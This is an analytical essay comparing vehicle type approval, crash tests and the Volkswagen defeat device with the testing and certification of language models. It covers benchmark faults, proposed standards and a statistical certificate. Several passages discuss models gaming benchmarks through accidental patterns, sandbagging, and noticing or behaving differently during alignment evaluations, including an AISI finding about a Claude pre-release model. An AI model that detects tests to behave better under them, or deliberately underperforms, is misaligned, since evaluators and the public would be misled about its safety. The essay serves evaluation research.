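The authority can inspect each factory's production checks at any time, and normally does so every two years. If the cars do not match the approved type, it can withdraw the approval. The maker must also report design changes. A change that affects the car's general shape, or changes its weight by more than 8%, requires a new crash test if the authority thinks the change would markedly affect the result. For smaller changes, a partial test or new paperwork may be enough.

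### A side-impact test in detail

In the UN side-impact test, a 950 kg trolley hits the side of a stationary car at a right angle at 50 km/h. The trolley has a crushable front that represents the front of another car. This front is 1.5 metres wide and half a metre high, and is made of six blocks of aluminium honeycomb.

A dummy sits in the front seat on the side that the trolley hits, normally the driver's side. It has the size and weight of an average man without the lower arms, and its metal and plastic skeleton is covered with rubber and foam. Its sensors record the measurements in the table.

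| Measurement | Highest value allowed |
|---|---|
| Head performance criterion | 1,000 |
| Compression of the ribs | 42 mm |
| Viscous criterion, which combines how far and how fast the chest is compressed | 1.0 m/s |
| Force on the pelvis | 6 kilonewtons |
| Force inside the abdomen | 2.5 kilonewtons |

The head performance criterion (HPC) depends on how strongly the head accelerates and for how long:

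HPC = t × a²·⁵

Here t is the length of an interval in seconds, and a is the head's average acceleration during that interval, in multiples of gravity. The result is the highest value for any interval while the head is touching part of the car. An average of 60 g for 0.03 seconds gives about 837, which passes. An average of 80 g for 0.02 seconds gives about 1,145, which fails.

The car's doors must also stay shut during the crash, but afterwards someone must be able to open at least one door per row of seats without tools. Fuel must not leak faster than 30 grams a minute. In an electric car, the battery must stay attached and must not catch fire or explode in the hour after the crash.

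The regulation also requires tests of the barrier, because a softer barrier would make every car look safer. For every 100 barrier faces, the manufacturer must crash one into an instrumented wall at 35 km/h. The face must absorb between 42 and 48 kilojoules, and the force on each block must stay within set limits. These tests serve the same purpose as checking a benchmark's grader with known answers.

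### Legal minimums and consumer ratings

A car that passes the legal tests can still protect its passengers much less well than competing cars do. Euro NCAP, a European consumer-information programme supported by governments and motoring organisations, therefore rates cars from zero to five stars. It cannot block sales, so a zero-star car can still be sold if it passes the legal tests.

Euro NCAP's *Side Mobile Barrier* describes a harder version of the side-impact test, in which a 1,400 kg trolley hits the car at 60 km/h. The trolley has about 194 kilojoules of kinetic energy, more than twice the 92 kilojoules in the legal test.

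Euro NCAP revises its tests as cars improve. For 23 years, its main frontal test was a harder version of the legal one, in which the car hit a fixed barrier with part of its front. Euro NCAP (2020) replaced this with a crash between the car and a moving barrier. The car and a 1,400 kg trolley travel towards each other, each at 50 km/h, and half the car's front strikes the barrier (CarTrade, *Euro NCAP toughens testing protocols*). The new test also measures how much damage the car would do to the other vehicle, and uses a more advanced dummy.

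By 2020, many cars had five stars. Kilpatrick (2020), in *Euro NCAP introduces tougher tests from 2020*, pointed out that the others had mostly lost points for missing technology, not for poor crash protection. The top rating had become less useful for comparing crash protection, as a language-model benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models when it saturates.

Because the tests change, ratings from different years are not directly comparable, and Euro NCAP warned buyers about this. Fiat's Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. Its rating fell because the tests were harder and competitors had added equipment that the Punto lacked, not because the design had become less safe in a crash.

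Carmakers also design for these ratings. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars and the ratings rose. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating. The original scores were accurate for drivers but overstated the protection for front passengers. The institute later began rating the passenger side too.

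### How far a crash test result extends

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that crash tests work because physics makes it possible to predict other crashes from the test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand slower ones, where the forces are smaller. They say no comparable theory exists for language models, which may pass a test by using an accidental pattern.

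One example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the benchmark contains the word "help", a model can get a perfect score by refusing any request with that word. It would then answer dangerous requests that don't contain the word.

Crash testing benefits from physics, but a car that passes at one speed may not be safe at lower speeds. Early US air bags inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults in slow crashes that they would probably have survived otherwise. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a rule issued in 2000, required air bags that were less dangerous to these people. NHTSA added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a baby to the existing dummy of an average man. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the car in one of the resulting tests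 may hit a wall at any speed up to 48 km/h, so a maker cannot prepare for only the highest speed.

Testers who choose items at random from a defined set of tasks can estimate how often a model will fail on other tasks from that set, even without a theory of how the model works. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore also go too far when they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size predicts future behaviour. Testers do need a theory, or further tests, to extend the result to tasks outside that set.

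### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, the official fuel consumption of a new car in Europe came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of 34 km/h. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. It found that in 2001 new cars used about 8% more fuel than the official figure, and in 2017 they used 39% more.

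A growing gap makes progress look faster than it is. The table applies the ICCT's estimates to the approximate official average for carbon dioxide emissions, which rise and fall with fuel use.

| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −30% |
| Gap | 8% | 39% | |
| Estimated emissions on the road | 184 g/km | 165 g/km | −10% |

About two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not appear on the road. Drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain this. Much of what carmakers did to lower their test results was legal. The rules allowed them to start the test with a fully charged battery and to leave out heavy optional equipment. EU emission limits and national car taxes gave them more reason to seek a low result.

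The EU began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a 30-minute test that reaches higher speeds and accounts for optional equipment. Using fuel records from German drivers, the ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption under the new test grew from about 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for cars from 2022.

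The European Commission got a higher figure from fuel meters built into cars, though the two sets of estimates cover different cars and drivers. Among cars first registered in 2021, petrol models used about 24% more fuel than their WLTP figures and diesel models about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because people drove them on electricity much less than the test assumed.

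Carmakers can also benefit from a worse test result. The EU planned to set its later emission targets as a percentage reduction from carmakers' 2020 WLTP results, so higher results would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring emissions 4.5% higher on average than their own WLTP measurements. Some had also started the test with a partly empty battery, which makes the engine burn extra fuel to recharge it. This resembles sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a language-model test.

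### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the time since the engine had started and the air pressure. On laboratory rollers, for example, a car's wheels turn but nobody steers. When these readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

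Volkswagen's deception went unnoticed for years, although US emissions rules are stricter than US crash rules and require a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before a car can be sold. The company had these certificates and European type approvals. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good results.

The ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. They tested two Volkswagens and a BMW and published the results in 2014.

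| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on one hilly route |

Both Volkswagens had met the emissions limit in a laboratory. The BMW, also a diesel, stayed near the limit on the road, so neither the measuring equipment nor the routes could easily explain the Volkswagens' higher emissions there.

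When California's regulator investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but new tests showed little improvement. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a defeat device, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the device.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had also agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners, reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018.

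The EU had begun work on an on-road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. The car drives through ordinary traffic in towns, in the country and on motorways while portable equipment measures its emissions. At first, the test allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80. The multiple fell to 1.43 for new types in 2020.

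Since September 2020, EU approval rules have required countries to check at least one car on the market for every 40,000 registered in the previous year. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. These checks make it harder for a maker to rely on a single known test. Language models that behave differently when they appear to be under test pose a similar problem.

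### Approving automated driving

An automated driving system has to deal with an enormous variety of traffic, which a crash test lasting a fraction of a second cannot represent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines scenario tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's evidence and an audit of how it manages safety. The original text, which the Commission has since amended, covers vehicles that drive themselves in a set area, on a set route or in a car park.

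Some scenarios have exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than:

v / (2b) + r + t / 2

Here v is the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other vehicle, b is its maximum deceleration, r is its reaction time and t is the time it takes to reach full braking. The regulation sets b at 6 m/s², r at 0.1 seconds and t at 0.3 seconds for vehicles whose passengers all wear seat belts.

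| Closing speed | Must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 seconds |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 seconds |

At a closing speed of 60 km/h, 1.64 seconds is a gap of about 27 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. If the gap is smaller, the automated vehicle may be unable to avoid a crash but should still reduce its severity.

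The maker must also devise scenarios that the regulation does not list, including rare events and equipment failures. The authority chooses some functions to test on a track, checks the vehicle in real traffic and simulates faults in individual parts. Makers may use computer simulations if they show that the results agree with physical tests, but simulations cannot replace the required physical tests.

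Auditors examine the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and updating the vehicle and for investigating incidents. If the maker passes the audit, it receives a certificate valid for at most three years. The authority can withdraw the certificate earlier if it finds serious faults that the maker does not promptly correct.

The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although makers may justify another measure. Under the 3/n rule used for aircraft, showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day. Authorities must therefore rely partly on the maker's analysis and on reports after approval. The vehicle must record collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and the software version in use, so that investigators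 can tell which version was responsible.

Crash reporting works only if companies give full accounts. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

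The UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval.

 A parallel set, the Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States that let makers certify their own vehicles.

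Both sets of rules require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules do not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent person, and that its maker must keep monitoring it after sale. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

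This approach can cover situations that no fixed list of tests includes, but it depends heavily on assessors' judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. To make decisions more consistent, the UN working group has been drafting guidance on what evidence to accept. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the guidance for discussion in September 2026.

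National rules may still differ. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United States planned to publish the draft Global Technical Regulation for public comment, while China was preparing a national regulation with more detailed requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but described them as a beginning that would need refinement as the technology develops.

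## Building a common test for language models

No single test applies to every language model on the market, and benchmark designers mostly set their own rules. In *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks*, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) link many of the faults in these tests to the lack of common standards. By contrast, they say, clear regulations and public consensus guide the testing of cars and aircraft.

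### A review of 23 benchmarks

McIntosh and colleagues reviewed 23 benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, from a search that ended in October 2023. They used a framework from cybersecurity that divides problems among people, processes and technology. They considered whether each benchmark measures abilities that matter in real use and whether a model could score well by exploiting the test.

They identified 11 common faults. The counts include benchmarks whose designers had acknowledged a fault but not fixed it.

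| Area | Fault | Benchmarks affected, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Results change with the format of the test | 22 |
| Technology | The test cannot separate reasoning from optimisation for the test | 22 |
| Technology | It does not balance helpful answers against harmless ones | 19 |
| Technology | It neglects differences between languages | 17 |
| Technology | It is hard to install or run at scale | 16 |
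| Technology | It relies on language models to write items or grade answers | 9 |
| Process | Different teams run it in different ways | 18 |
| Process | It takes a long time to run | 18 |
| Process | Results depend on how the tester words the prompt | 14 |
| People | Its writers or graders differ in background and judgement | 19 |
| People | It neglects differences in cultural and political norms | 18 |

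The team based these counts on its own reading of the benchmark papers and did not rerun the tests. Some of its judgements are hard to defend. For example, it counts HumanEval as faulty for not balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, which a programming test does not need to do. The paper is also inconsistent about HaluEval, a test of whether models make things up. Its table marks all six technology faults as fixed or absent in HaluEval, but its text lists HaluEval among the benchmarks that have them.

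McIntosh and colleagues propose a procedure modelled on hiring. A benchmark would screen out weak candidates, as an aptitude test does. Testers would then examine how a model behaves in realistic situations, as in a job interview, and audit it regularly after release, as in a probation period. The team leaves the details to future research. It also doubts that one benchmark could suit every culture, and suggests separate ones for particular settings.

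### How the testing regimes compare

The paper's only source for its contrast with cars and aircraft is a 2015 article on comparing transport safety performance. The table gives a more detailed comparison.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | Authorities write the rules and expert committees write technical standards | Governments, through a UN forum or a national agency | Universities, AI developers and testing companies |
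| How do people object? | Committee ballots and public consultations | Negotiation between governments and public comment on draft rules | Papers, forum posts and bug reports, which the designers may ignore |
| What is the test based on? | The effects of possible failures | Common types of crash and the injuries they cause | Sometimes a real task, often whatever items are easy to obtain |
| Is there a pass mark? | Yes, such as evacuation within 90 seconds | Yes, such as a limit on compression of the ribs | Rarely |
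| Who runs the test? | The maker, with checks by the authority | A technical service under UN rules, or the maker in the United States | Usually the developer, sometimes an independent tester |
| Who is liable? | The maker must supply corrections for unsafe faults | The maker must remedy defects and may face penalties | General consumer and product law applies, with no special duty attached to a score |
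| What happens after release? | Compulsory fault reports and corrections | Market checks and recalls | The developer can change the model without repeating the benchmark |

McIntosh and colleagues are right that cars and aircraft have stronger institutions behind their tests. Someone who thinks an aviation standard is wrong can submit a comment that the committee must address, but the reader who reported broken items in SWE-Bench Pro got no answer.

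The contrast in test quality is weaker. The gap between Europe's official fuel figures and real-world consumption grew for 16 years, and Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Public consensus is also less complete than the paper implies, because employees of the regulated companies help write many of the standards and countries still disagree about the rules.

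American carmakers certify their own cars, much as AI developers test their own models. The main difference is that a carmaker must meet a limit that someone else has set, and must recall the cars if they turn out to exceed it, while an AI developer usually chooses both the test and what counts as a good result.

### Evaluations presented as standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in a Yale law journal, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI companies present their own evaluations as if they were standards. Experts develop a technical standard by consensus, usually through a recognised body that lets the people affected take part. In most industries, an evaluation then checks whether a product meets the standard. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and takes the standard's place.

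An evaluation can gain the authority of a standard without going through the same process. A developer that publishes a test of fairness or child safety seems like an expert on the subject, even if nobody outside the company agreed on what the test should measure. Because there are many tests and little agreement on which are good, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

The essay cites OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety" and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the testing of AI was far less developed than that of aircraft and cars. Abdu and Jacobs interpret the comparison as a reason to delay regulation and keep industry experts in charge. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money to make testing effective but does not ask for a delay. Their evidence consists mainly of such statements, so it shows how companies describe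 their tests but not how often policymakers are misled.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think turning evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem. Companies have promoted complicated standards to keep out competitors, and have paid for the research that committees relied on. They recommend agreeing on the standard before designing the evaluation, and giving the public and experts on the relevant harms a say in both.

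### What makes language models harder to certify

The same model can draft a letter, repair a program or answer a patient's question, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. An authority could therefore certify one use instead of the whole model, just as EU approval of an automated vehicle can be limited to a set route. The certificate would name the task, the users, the prompt and tools, and any human checks. A system certified to sort a clinic's messages could not then be sold as a source of medical advice. Dangers that do not depend on the buyer's purpose, such as help with making weapons, would still require tests of the model itself.

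Language models can change quickly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another and gained the ability to handle images. A standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. McIntosh and colleagues note that some large evaluations take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have updated the model.

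Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit rules, similar to bodies in aviation, nuclear power and accounting. It would examine how companies build models as well as the finished models, because a test may not reveal that someone has tampered with the training data. A board could react faster than a legislature, though the companies it oversees might gain too much influence over it, as has happened in other industries. An authority could require a new test after every important change to a model, but this is practical only if the test is largely automatic.

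Language models have no agreed pass marks, and no measurement can determine how many mistakes are acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compare choosing an acceptable level of risk to setting a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. They find that the main AI rules in the EU, China and the United States do not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. For some uses, regulators could start from the error rate of competent people doing the same work, as the new UN rules for automated driving do.

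Published tests become training data, so a language model may pass by reproducing answers it was trained on. Crash tests don't have this problem, because a carmaker who knows every detail of the test still has to build a car that withstands the crash. Whoever runs a common test for language models could publish the method and some practice items but keep the official items private.

Private items can still reach the wrong people. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to its questions and many of the answers, but the public did not know this at the time. Even without training on the items, a developer with this access could use them to choose which version of a model to release. An independent body should therefore control the official items.

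The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. If it did, the results would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use and would probably make it look safer than it is.

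Regulators responded to Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on real roads. The equivalent for a language model is to build tests from records of real work and to monitor the model after release. Both make it harder for a model to tell a test from normal use, but a tester can never rule out that it has done so. Monitoring also finds some faults only after they have caused harm.

### Voluntary schemes and technical standards

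MLCommons, an association of companies and other organisations, runs a set of safety and security benchmarks called AILuminate. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme based on them, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would practise on private benchmarks while improving a model, then put it through an official test. The programme would summarise the results in a risk label that buyers without technical training could understand. MLCommons also plans versions for particular languages, regions and industries.

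The programme would address two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks by keeping its official items private and having someone other than the developer verify the results. But taking part is voluntary, and some of its backers develop models it could test. Abdu and Jacobs criticise a similar situation, although an association with more than 125 members can hear more objections than one company can.

MLCommons compares its work with the New Car Assessment Program's safety ratings. MLCommons reports that the share of cars with five stars rose from almost none to more than 86% in one large market over several decades. This is good evidence that carmakers respond to ratings that buyers notice, but it does not show how much safety improved outside the tests. Small SUVs once earned top ratings while protecting only the driver well.

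MLCommons sees its benchmarks as a complement to the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These bodies set broad requirements, and MLCommons wants to supply the measurements that show whether a system meets them. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on AI testing and assurance.

ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, considers whether testing should be more demanding for complex or high-impact systems. It compares a simple model that estimates people's disposable income to choose advertisements with a large neural network that estimates it to help a bank decide on housing loans. The neural network needs stricter testing because a mistake could deprive someone of a home.

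Members voted on the final draft of TR 42106 between December 2025 and February 2026, and a standards catalogue listed it as under publication. As a technical report, it describes possible approaches and sets no requirements. It defines a benchmark as a reference point for comparison, but AI researchers usually use the word for the test itself. A regulator who asks for "a benchmark" could therefore mean either a target or a set of questions.

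The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk, with a supplement on generative AI that lists more than 400 suggested actions. In January 2026 it also published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Both are voluntary. The guidance could make scores easier to compare, but it does not set a passing score.

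### Laws on testing in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, to show that the systems are accurate, robust and secure before selling them. Levy and Perl point out that the Act does not say what evidence would prove this, and that providers largely assess their own systems. European standards bodies are drafting the technical details. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law.

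The EU has also delayed these duties, which will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Separate rules cover general-purpose models and add duties for any whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a limit that can be applied without testing the model.

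Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the consortium's work could lead to compulsory external technical audits of the most capable models before companies deploy them in the EU.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the full US House of Representatives by mid-September. One of the bills would require outside audits of developers of advanced AI. The same month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

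Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
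- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others.

None of the three is law. Meanwhile, the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

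Developers are trying to influence the legislation too. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

Outside testing does not guarantee a useful result either. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, surveys American plans for such testing in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might cite a narrow audit as proof that its whole product is safe.

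The table compares the schemes by who makes the decision and what happens to a system that does badly.

| Scheme | Who decides? | What is tested? | What follows from failing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate assurance programme | MLCommons | The safety and security of a model's answers | A poor risk label, which buyers may ignore |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | National standards bodies, by vote | Nothing directly, since it gives guidance on testing | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
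| TR 42106 | National standards bodies, by vote | Nothing, since it is an overview | Nothing |
| NIST guidance | Whoever runs the test | Whatever the tester chooses | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, under rules set by law | Accuracy, robustness and security, among other requirements | The provider may not sell the system in the EU |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | A new US regulator | Dangers from advanced models | The government could block the model |

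Only the EU Act and the US bills set legal penalties for failure, and neither yet has a detailed test with a numerical pass mark. MLCommons has the tests but cannot keep a model off the market.

### A statistical certificate for one use

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage way to connect a pass mark to a test. First, an authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and defines the range of inputs, ε, that the certificate will cover. Then the developer tests the system and calculates an upper limit for its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ. The tester does not need access to the system's weights, and anyone with the same settings can repeat the test.

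Suppose a clinic wants a language model to read patients' messages and pass the urgent ones to a nurse immediately. The authority decides that the model may miss at most 1% of urgent messages and wants 99% confidence in the result. The certificate will cover ordinary typing errors, abbreviations and changes of wording.

The developer then collects a random sample of messages that nurses have judged urgent and makes many small changes to each. For every message, the developer estimates the chance that such a change would make the model miss it. Levy and Perl average these chances and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true one:

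margin = √[ ln(1/α) / (2n) ]

Here n is the number of messages, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong, which is 0.01 for 99% confidence. If the average is zero, the margin can be at most 1 percentage point, which requires about 23,000 messages. If the average is 0.5%, the margin can be at most 0.5 percentage points, and the developer needs about 92,000 messages.

A simpler test needs far fewer changed messages. The developer makes one random change to each message and counts how many the model misses. At 99% confidence, the 3/n rule for aircraft becomes about 4.6/n, so 459 messages without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 1%. The table compares the two methods when the test finds no failures.

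| Highest acceptable failure rate | Sample with Hoeffding's inequality | Sample with a simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

The smaller test is hard to pass, even for a good model. A model whose true miss rate for urgent messages is 0.5%, half what the authority allows, would get through 459 messages without a miss only about 10% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few misses would fail fewer good models.

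The last row shows the target from Levy and Perl's own example, the camera system of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They say a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it. At a million images a second, the Hoeffding test would take about 73,000 years. The units also differ, because the target is one failure in a billion hours while the test measures failures per image. The example illustrates the procedure and includes no results from a real braking system.

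Another problem is that the method tests only inputs the system already handles correctly. Suppose the clinic's model misses 5% of urgent messages as patients wrote them, and small changes make it miss 0.5% of the rest. Its real failure rate is about 5.5%, but the certificate would be based on the 0.5%. The method measures whether correct answers are stable, but the clinic also needs to know how many answers are correct. Including every urgent message in the simple count solves this.

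The method uses the model's confidence scores to estimate very small chances of failure. For each changed input, the tester records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if no mistake occurred in the test.

Levy and Perl regard this assumption as the most serious threat to the method. It often fails when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. In two such cases, the true failure rates were 5% to 6% and the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of them, but an error of that size would be more than a million times a target failure rate of one in a billion. A bell curve also reaches a probability of one in a billion about six standard deviations from its average, and a sample of ordinary size has no data that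 far out to show whether the curve fits.

One remedy in the paper is to change the range of inputs until the scores follow a bell curve, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. For the clinic, this would make the formula usable but leave out typing errors, which patients do make. Counting misses directly is better because it does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

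The weakest assumption is that the test sample represents the messages the model will receive in service, since no formula can correct an unrepresentative sample. Last year's messages may contain few descriptions of a new disease. Patients may write differently once they know that a machine reads their messages first, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test. The clinic would need to keep checking a random sample of the messages the model did not pass on, and the authority would need the power to withdraw the certificate if the model missed too many that it should have passed on.
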